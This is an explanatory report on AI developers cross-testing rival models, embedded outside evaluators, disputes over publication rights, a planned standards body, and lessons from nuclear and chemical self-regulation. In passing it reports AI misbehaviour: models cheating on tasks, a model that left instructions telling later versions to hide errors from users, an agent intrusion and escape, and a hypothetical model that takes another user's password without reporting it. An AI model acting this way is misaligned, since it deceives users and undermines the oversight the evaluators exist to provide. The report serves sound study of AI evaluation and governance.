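| Scheming tasks | OpenAI developed nearly all of them against its own smaller reasoning models | Claude | OpenAI |
| Jailbreak grading | The automatic grader mistook subtle refusals for compliance, more often with Claude | OpenAI's models | OpenAI |
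| Tool use in simulated conversations | Anthropic used a text format designed for Claude; GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of transcripts | Claude | Bowman and colleagues |
| Blackmail and similar scenarios | Anthropic designed them around Claude's known faults | OpenAI's models | Bowman and colleagues |

These biases can change how a result should be read. OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models on the scheming tasks, but it had designed those tasks to catch its own models. Claude might have done worse on tasks designed to catch Claude. Both companies warned against precise comparisons. OpenAI suggested more standardised test software for future exercises, which it thought government institutes and other independent evaluators could help provide. Common tests would matter more in a joint scheme, where a score might affect a launch.

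### Public models and no launch to delay

Customers had been using all six models before the tests began. Anthropic found this somewhat reassuring, because it thought models in wide use for some time were unlikely to produce further major surprises. Reviewers of an unreleased model don't have that reassurance. According to NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, the US and British institutes had already tested an unreleased model, OpenAI's o1, and shared their findings with the company before the model's release in December 2024.

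GPT-5 was not available during the tests. OpenAI launched it as its new flagship on 7 August, twenty days before the reports came out, so Anthropic's published findings covered only OpenAI's older models. Anthropic also left out o3-pro because it did not work with the API that Anthropic's test software supported. The tested models were already on sale, and neither company could delay a release based on its findings.

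Newer models have superseded all six, so the 2025 figures are not a sound basis for judging current ones. By December 2026 the companies' models included GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. The article describes tests by Gray Swan, a startup that compares models from many developers and says it pays for its public assessments itself. In 25 scenarios designed to tempt models into cheating on a task, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. A company that is not a rival developer can therefore make such side-by-side comparisons, though it still needs the developer's help to get the filters relaxed.

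The two companies drew different lessons about repeating the exercise. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba argued that such collaboration was becoming more important (Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*). Bowman and colleagues welcomed the precedent but expected closely coordinated tests to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety work, because the exercise took a lot of organising and testers had to learn how to use unfamiliar models. Bowman and colleagues thought that publishing tests for anyone to run would be easier to scale up.

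### The dispute over access to Claude

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API after the tests but before the reports came out. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* quotes a WIRED report that this happened "on Tuesday". *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) dates the announcement to Friday 1 August, so the Tuesday was 29 July 2025.

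Anthropic said it blocked OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, before GPT-5 launched. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product. They also forbid reverse engineering, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing it with its own models on coding, writing and safety. OpenAI called this "industry standard" and the decision disappointing. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, The American Bazaar reported.

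The complaint was about product development, and the companies still published the cross-test four weeks later. But safety testing is hard to distinguish from product development. A company that measures how well a rival's model writes code may be assessing a danger, looking for a target to beat, or both, and the requests it sends can look the same. A cross-testing agreement would need to specify which staff may use the access and what they may do with the results.

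### The draft agreement of 2026

The agreement the companies' lawyers worked on in early 2026 would have settled part of this. Under the terms relayed by 华尔街见闻, each company would have had roughly the same access as in 2025, but the agreement would have been legally binding and would have banned each from keeping the other's data. A binding contract could have made it harder for either company to withdraw access during a test.

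The ban on keeping data would help to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's outputs. A tester collects many such outputs. If the turns alternated evenly, the conversations behind Anthropic's misuse scores contained about 26,000 replies from the tested models, although transcripts about bombs and delusions would be poor training material for a coding product. But if "data" included the model's answers, the tester would have no transcripts to show when the developer disputed a finding, or to compare with a later version's answers.

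There is no known report that the companies signed the deal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that they abandoned it for unknown reasons, but Ehsan's source is a podcast's summary of other coverage. The person SBS cites is uncertain, which is a reason to doubt any firm account of how the deal ended.

Ehsan gives some reasons why such a deal might fail. One is that a tester learns where a competitor's model breaks. This objection is weaker against the 2026 draft than against a review of unreleased models, because any customer can probe a commercial model through the API, though not with its filters relaxed. Another reason is liability. Musk has said that a company's liability would be "enormous" if it released a model after a rival had raised a red flag. That prospect would make a warning hard to ignore, but it also gives a company's lawyers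 a reason not to invite one. Ehsan concludes that voluntary cross-testing may be unstable, since a company that stays out avoids the written record. This is plausible, but the two companies returned to negotiate a second round even after the 2025 reports had criticized both companies' models in detail. Separately, Amodei worries that cooperation between leading developers could break competition law.

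OpenAI has since offered independent evaluators much more access than the draft would have given Anthropic. According to ITPro, this can include model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. A developer has good commercial reasons to keep all of these from a competitor.

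## Who reviews, who may publish and who may block a release

An evaluator's decision rights are what its agreement with the developer, or a law, allows it to do if it finds a serious fault before launch. At a minimum, it can advise, which means telling the developer privately. It may also have the right to publish the finding, delay the launch for a set time, or block the launch until the developer fixes the fault. The outside evaluators now working with OpenAI and Anthropic can advise and, within limits, publish, but none is reported to have the right to delay or block a release.

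### One finding under four rules

Suppose a developer gives evaluators a new model 30 days before launch. On day 12, the evaluators find that when the model lacks a password it needs for a task, it takes another user's password in 2% of runs and doesn't mention this in its report on the task. The developer expects a fix and a retest to take four weeks, until day 40.

If the evaluators can only advise, the developer decides whether to wait. It might launch on day 30 and fix the model ten days later. If customers give the model 50,000 tasks of this kind in those ten days, it will take another user's password about 1,000 times, and the public may never learn that the developer knew about the problem. But the developer has less reason to keep out evaluators who can only advise, because a private warning does it little harm.

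If the evaluators can publish before day 30, customers can keep the model away from shared computers or wait for the repaired version. A report on day 45 would be too late for the first customers. The developer can still launch on time after an early report, but it will have to explain why. A detailed report could also help attackers, so the evaluators might describe the fault but withhold the prompts that trigger it.

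A right to delay the launch by up to 14 days could move it to day 44, four days after the developer expects to finish. The developer would then lose 14 of the 49 days for which a leading model typically stays ahead. After the delay, the developer would be allowed to launch even if the model had failed its retest.

If evaluators can block a release, the model stays off the market until they accept the developer's fix. This protects customers best if the finding is correct. But the finding may be wrong, perhaps because the test instructions implied that the model was allowed to use any password it found. The developer then loses sales and customers go without a useful product for an indefinite period. A right to block therefore needs a written standard for what counts as a serious fault, and someone to hear appeals. Giving this right to a rival would be risky because the rival could gain from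 each extra day of delay.

An evaluator may have the right to block a release but not to publish its findings, or the reverse. If it could block but not publish, outsiders would see only that the model was late. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations inside a developer may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. Publishing a finding can give it some influence even when the evaluator has no formal power over the launch.

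### SAFA as planned

According to 李, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) to have more power to put standards into practice than the Frontier Model Forum, whose aims also include industry safety standards. The idea came from a July proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. SAFA's four main tasks would be to support outside testing before deployment, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and certify independent auditors.

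The founders have not decided whether SAFA would also run tests. Some members of the working group think CAISI lacks the resources to test increasingly complex models and want to supplement CAISI's existing tests. If SAFA ran tests, it would need access to its members' unreleased models, its own technical staff and secure places to run the models. If it only wrote standards, each developer could keep choosing who examined its models.

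It is also unclear what SAFA could do about a bad result. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the reports do not set out its enforcement powers. The three companies modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, but that does not show that SAFA could punish a member or stop a launch.

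The working group has considered several people for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, including Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump White House adviser on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden; former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. According to ETV Bharat, the companies have approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive and have contacted Prabhakar. 李 adds that the group had not formally approached everyone on the list and that some may no longer be under consideration.

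The two reported candidates for scientific adviser have the technical background, but each has a potential conflict of interest. Beth Barnes founded and runs METR, which might seek certification from SAFA. Paul Christiano advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and OpenAI would be subject to SAFA's standards.

SAFA would decide which models count as frontier models and need assessment. The working group did not expect the first reviews to include Meta or many developers of open-source models, although SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some in the industry fear that these developers would struggle to influence the standards. The Straits Times reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere competes with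 the founders, but his objection is reasonable if they write the rules before anyone else can join.

As of 4 December 2026, SAFA was still a plan, with no announced chief executive, membership rules or first review. An aggregator's claim that it has already launched has no known primary source.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a laboratory, in principle with access like an employee's. They are already at work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that they are needed because tests of the final version miss risks that arise during internal use, as happened in the Hugging Face case.

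Amodei promised on 12 September that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match him. That month, Anthropic named Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Reuters, Anthropic said then that it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report their findings. METR now has close to employee-level access at Anthropic, with the exclusions already described.

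OpenAI's first agreements, announced on 16 November, are for pilots with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the systems that align and control them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives an example of what the team might find. OpenAI had earlier reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions advising its future versions to hide errors from users. Apollo can examine training data and records of which behaviour training rewarded, so it may be able to tell why a model started doing this.

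METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is adjusted towards the attempts that score well. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI as saying that METR can set its own priorities within that run. This is an improvement on METR's earlier review of GPT-5.6 Sol, when it had only API access to the model. But METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment and asked to analyse internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed scope was narrower.

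Transluce, a nonprofit research group, will check whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough to catch deception, manipulation and cheating. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group will also see safety cases, the developer's structured arguments that a model is safe to use in a particular way. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer), will monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. This sounds more like technical help than an independent assessment, although Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns.

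| Evaluator | Duration | What it may see | What it assesses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant code, training data and flagged behaviour | Whether models subvert oversight and whether OpenAI would detect it | UA.News; thezvi |
| METR | Not announced | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Misbehaviour in that run; a broader test of monitoring is under discussion | thezvi |
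| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only; raw chain of thought; selected tests and safety cases | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Transluce |
| Goodfire | Not announced | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, not further defined | Training runs, unwanted behaviour and alignment | ITPro |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff. The messages matter because the failures before the Hugging Face intrusion included people not acting on alarms, which staff may have discussed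 in writing. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

In September, OpenAI named four areas for outside assessment: safety cases, critical safeguards, dangerous capabilities and serious misalignment incidents, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*. The November pilots focus on alignment and safeguards. None of them is set up to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator.

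More access also gives reviewers more material to read. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, they had so many records that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, who later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Apollo's six people will have much longer than the investigators' six days, but they will also have four questions to answer.

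### The dispute over publication

When Amodei made his promise, he also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them. But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications, according to two people familiar with the talks who spoke to Reuters.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its earlier contracts that show how much control a developer can have. Evaluators had to submit their work for written approval before publishing it. The contracts also treated a model's outputs, and any work based on them, as confidential if the model was not yet public on the proposed publication date. Under those terms, the evaluators who found the password fault on day 12 would have needed OpenAI's consent to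 warn customers before launch or to publish a report afterwards. If OpenAI had never released the model, the finding could have remained confidential, although another excerpt ends confidentiality after two years for anything that is not a trade secret.

The companies' main worry is that evaluators could take valuable methods to a competitor. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any ban the companies adopted probably applies to individuals rather than whole organizations. Even a ban on individuals would prevent the same person from comparing the two companies' safeguards directly, and it would leave each company with fewer specialists to draw on from an already small pool. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists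 conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols.

Information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. An evaluator would want to publish how OpenAI's automatic reward encouraged cheating before the Hugging Face intrusion, but OpenAI could reasonably argue that those details would help competitors train their models.

Anthropic told Reuters that the account of its demands did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. For new evaluators, it said it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides establish a working relationship. By 8 October its talks with some evaluators had apparently moved in this direction. A new evaluator's first report, which might contain the most surprising findings, would still be subject to Anthropic's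 approval.

OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. If OpenAI keeps to this, it will have given up a power its 2025 contracts gave it.

The November terms give evaluators some protection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Transluce has editorial control, subject to similar redactions, and will disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused. Readers who learn that important evidence is missing can't judge that evidence, but they can treat the conclusion with more caution.

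Apollo and Transluce face other restrictions on what they may publish. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from talking to an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion was one of these, so if Transluce found a similar danger in December, it couldn't tell the public. The full findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood to publish on the Hugging Face case, but Hugging Face had already made the attack public.

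The timing of publication is also open to dispute. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles call for time to fix findings before publication. Such a delay is sensible when a report would show attackers how to exploit a fault. But in the password example, if the developer launched on day 30 and the evaluators had to wait for the fix on day 40, customers would have no warning during the ten days when they most needed one.

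### How independent the evaluators are

A developer can influence an evaluator by selecting it, paying it, controlling its access or ending its work. OpenAI and Anthropic select their own evaluators, and OpenAI also approves the individual members of Transluce's team. Transluce says this lets OpenAI screen for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. The screening is reasonable for people who will work with unreleased models, but a developer could also use it to keep out a persistent critic. Under the reported plan, SAFA would certify auditors. It could reduce the problem by also assigning those auditors to developers, but the plan doesn't include that.

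Payment is the easiest of the four to deal with. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, says that no payment depends on the results, and notes that some decline the money. Transluce and its staff are taking no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire may receive another offer, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

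OpenAI's control over access gives it more influence than its money does. It can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, and it chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation would not let the company decide so much of what evaluators examine. OpenAI has agreed not to hide data from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo would struggle to check this because it can't inspect what OpenAI withholds. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the foundation's committee, which is more independent than the staff running the pilot but is still part of the same organisation.

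Transluce's published terms do not specify whether OpenAI can end the pilot early, but it lasts only six weeks and OpenAI can decline to renew it. Both sides intend to follow it in early 2027 with a longer assessment whose scope would include how test results affect release decisions, but they have not finalised the details. Transluce may therefore be negotiating for further access while writing a report critical of OpenAI.

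OpenAI can also dismiss the employees on whom evaluators rely. It recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation, including Tomek Korbak, the technical contact for the two outside groups. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. All three have since criticised the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise, though they have a grievance against the company. It is not publicly known whether the dismissals were justified. Even if they were, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell an evaluator.

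So far, this dependence has not prevented critical findings. METR reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, and its report with Redwood described how hundreds of agents had joined the attack. The two groups changed that report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that, apart from redacting non-public information, they removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. A stronger right to publish would not remove that worry, because OpenAI could still refuse the next investigation.

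## Why companies join, comply or leave

A developer can refuse the next review, so a voluntary scheme lasts only while its members think it is worthwhile. Each developer bears most of the burden of its own review but shares much of the benefit with its competitors, including any that skip their own reviews. Researchers have studied how well the nuclear and chemical industries dealt with the same problem.

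### Gains and costs

Some benefits of review go directly to the developer. Outside specialists may find faults that its own staff missed, customers and officials have more reason to trust the model, and the company gets a say in standards that may later become law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also claims an advantage in hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Zvi, who writes a newsletter on AI, likes this but warns that candidates may praise Anthropic's safety practices to fit in there, which would give rivals an exaggerated idea of how much recruits care.

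An industry's good reputation benefits every company in it. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes how American chemical companies learned this in the 1980s, when the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, largely because of a few well-publicised accidents. The worst, at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's polls found that only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. AI developers may be in a similar position, since Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that OpenAI's Hugging Face incident raised doubts about the pace of the whole industry. A company can also gain from a trade association's work without joining, as Nash points out in a study of environmental codes.

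Pre-release review can delay releases, expose secrets and reduce sales. In its share prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* by Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of the company. Amodei said Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months (Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*). Tech Trenches quotes his estimate that the delay probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

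### An illustration with three developers

Suppose three developers each have a model to release. A review costs a developer 30 in staff time and delayed sales. Each model released without review costs each of the three developers 12, including the one that released it, through accidents, lost trust and stricter laws. These numbers are invented. The table shows what one developer loses depending on what the other two do.

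| The developer's choice | Both rivals review | One rival skips | Both rivals skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | 30 | 42 | 54 |
| Skip | 12 | 24 | 36 |

Each developer loses 30 if all three review and 36 if all three skip, so they are better off if all review. But whatever the other two do, a developer saves 18 by skipping, because it avoids the 30 and adds only 12 to its own losses. Its rivals bear another 24 between them. A developer that cares only about its own losses will therefore skip unless the penalty for skipping is at least 18.

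This conflict arises whenever a review costs more than 12, the damage an unreviewed release does to its own developer, but less than 36, the damage it does to all three developers. If reviews cost less than 12, every developer would carry them out without an agreement, and if they cost more than 36, the group would be better off without them. Cheaper reviews therefore reduce the need for penalties, but they may also find fewer problems.

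The penalty has to be larger if a company might not be caught. Other members would easily notice a missing review, but they could overlook a superficial one. If they detected superficial reviews only half the time, the penalty would have to be at least 36. A company must also lose at least 18 by leaving the scheme, or it could resign to avoid the penalty.

Rivals can sometimes penalize a developer for skipping review by ending their own reviews. Suppose the other two stop reviewing for good after one developer skips. That developer saves 18 once, then loses an extra 6 in each later round because everyone skips. It breaks even after three later rounds and is worse off from the fourth. This threat can keep a small group reviewing, provided its members can see what the others do and expect to keep competing on similar terms. A developer that thinks its next model will put it permanently ahead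 has less reason to worry about losses in later rounds.

If a fourth developer stays outside the scheme and never has its models reviewed, its release adds 12 to everyone's losses whatever the members do. It also takes sales worth 8 from each member while they wait for their reviews. A member then loses 38 by undergoing review and saves 26 by skipping it, so the penalty for skipping must rise to 26. Even if the penalty works, each member loses 50 (30 + 8 + 12), compared with 48 (36 + 12) if they all skip, so the members would do better to dissolve the scheme. With the other numbers unchanged, this is true once each member loses more than 6 in sales to outsiders.

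Real developers also differ. King and Lenox cite DuPont as a company so large and closely identified with its industry that it gains from better standards even if others contribute nothing. If one developer would lose 35 instead of 12 from an unreviewed release, it would pay for the review regardless of what the others did.

### Pauses and changed commitments

Anthropic used to have a policy of pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The illustration predicts this for a company that would lose sales to a competitor that keeps going. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic later pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed this pledge, arguing that at least one rival never would. That forecast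 is fair, but a conditional pledge can still be useful because rivals and legislators can learn from it what the company would accept if the condition were met.

OpenAI gave up a launch without any such condition. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given in internal tests. OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to wait. After the Hugging Face break-in, another escape would probably have damaged OpenAI more than a first one would have damaged a competitor, and customers have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI lost one release but kept the product line, and GPT-6.2 Astra was in use by December.

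On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main reasons, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), were to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Under an experimental rule, the company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

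Anthropic is also withholding some frontier models from general release until it gets better at detecting and preventing misuse. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company is moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring. But smaller-scale research continues, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its stock market debut.

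If the six weeks delay the model's release to customers by the same amount, the sacrifice is substantial, because the median lead on Epoch AI's index is only 49 days. But Anthropic may make up some of the time. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites a METR estimate that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

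Outsiders can't easily verify the delay. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. The company's prospectus, filed on 26 October, is some evidence that the delay was not invented. It had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. For this reason, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something.

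The company's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, WPXI reports. But MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forces funds that track them to buy it, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

In the illustration, a company that faces no penalty never gives up anything for safety. Anthropic did give something up, probably because much of the benefit was its own. If someone stole its model weights, Anthropic would suffer most of the commercial loss, so it has good reason to protect them whatever its competitors do. It also chose the length of the delay and will judge for itself when the work is good enough. In a joint review, other people would make at least some of those decisions, and Anthropic's conduct in November is weak evidence that it would accept their decisions.

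### Scores for the 2023 commitments

The voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 had no penalty for breaking them and no one to monitor them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed by 2024 on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the eight commitments. The researchers counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two of them scored every company independently and agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest.

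The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed a year after most of the others, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%. The leading developers founded the forum, and several of the lower-scoring companies barely develop the kind of models the commitments were meant to cover, so the forum should not get credit for the whole difference.

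Companies did best on commitments that took little effort to meet. All 16 had joined a forum for sharing information, because membership of a large government consortium counted. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave its testers access to their models. They were also the only two whose red-teaming covered every risk on the White House list. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights. The average score for that commitment is 17% in the paper's abstract and 22.9% in its results section, but the lower figure fits the scores reported for individual companies.

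These scores measure disclosure, and a company may protect its weights well without publishing how. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something that worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study also cannot show what companies would have done without the commitments. A journalist at MIT Technology Review had earlier questioned the seven original signatories, six of which replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less evidence of information sharing.

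More detailed requirements might not solve the problem. Zvi doubts anyone could specify a risk report that an unwilling developer would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and kept another as its actual policy.

### Nuclear operators and INPO

American nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. It is the closest long-running equivalent to the peer review that Musk proposed. INPO's own experienced staff evaluate plants with help from people lent by other operators. A presentation published by CSIS, a Washington policy institute, describes the on-site evaluations as intrusive and comprehensive. The industry helps develop the standards, but INPO makes the final decisions, and it reports its findings to chief executives.

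If reviewers find a large enough gap, they write it up as an area for improvement, Jeff Place of INPO explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO also collects performance data between reviews, down to individual components, and each operator can compare its plants with the rest of the industry.

INPO membership is voluntary in law, but nuclear operators have strong reasons to cooperate, some of them financial. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* attributes their support to recognizing that one operator's conduct affects all the others. Devanney, a commentator who thinks INPO does a better job than the NRC, argues that federal nuclear liability law makes the plants insure one another, and that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance.

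The government can also act on what INPO finds. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC, which could then inspect the plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* also notes that the NRC had traditionally left management strategy to the operators, and that INPO largely filled this gap.

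Most accounts of INPO's results are favourable. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main book on the subject, describes INPO as a surprising success. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), by NEI, which represents the industry, reports twenty years of steady improvement in safety and reliability. It credits the operators' own safety culture and the NRC as well as INPO.

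It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that in concentrated industries almost every company tends to join such a programme at the same time, so researchers have no non-members to compare with the members. This applies to INPO because every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, although several startups are now reluctant to join, according to E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*.

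INPO's admirers have not generally proposed it as a replacement for regulation. When a White House commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the commission's co-chairman said any such body would supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in October 1989 to improve its members' safety and environmental performance, and thereby their reputation. Every member had to adopt the programme, which had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what companies had to organise but set no limits on pollution. For example, one code required "ongoing reduction" of waste, but each company decided how much.

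Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive, which no outsider had to check. A member of the association's board called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote their paper.

King and Lenox tested the programme with emissions reports that American factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. They classed a plant as relatively dirty if it emitted more than that.

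Larger and better-known companies were more likely to take part, as one would expect if they had more reputation to lose. So were companies with relatively dirty plants, a pattern economists call adverse selection. If membership makes every company look equally responsible and nobody checks how members behave, companies with something to hide gain the most from joining.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members, relative to other plants in their sectors. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox looked at changes within each company over time, so they were cautious about claiming that the programme had done harm, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and non-members began improving faster after 1990 while members did not. King and Lenox suggest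 that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it.

Members' plants may have been dirtier because they were harder to clean up, and this, rather than the programme, could explain their slow progress. To estimate the effect of membership separately from the reasons for joining, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked at each company's other plants. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company, but that pressure does not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits.

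A study of 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 found no average reduction in pollution per employee attributable to Responsible Care. In some versions of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7–9%, roughly cancelling a year of the industry's normal progress. The method assumes that cleaner technology at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up another, which the researchers tested statistically. Two studies reached similar conclusions by different methods, so the evidence that the early programme failed to cut pollution is fairly strong.

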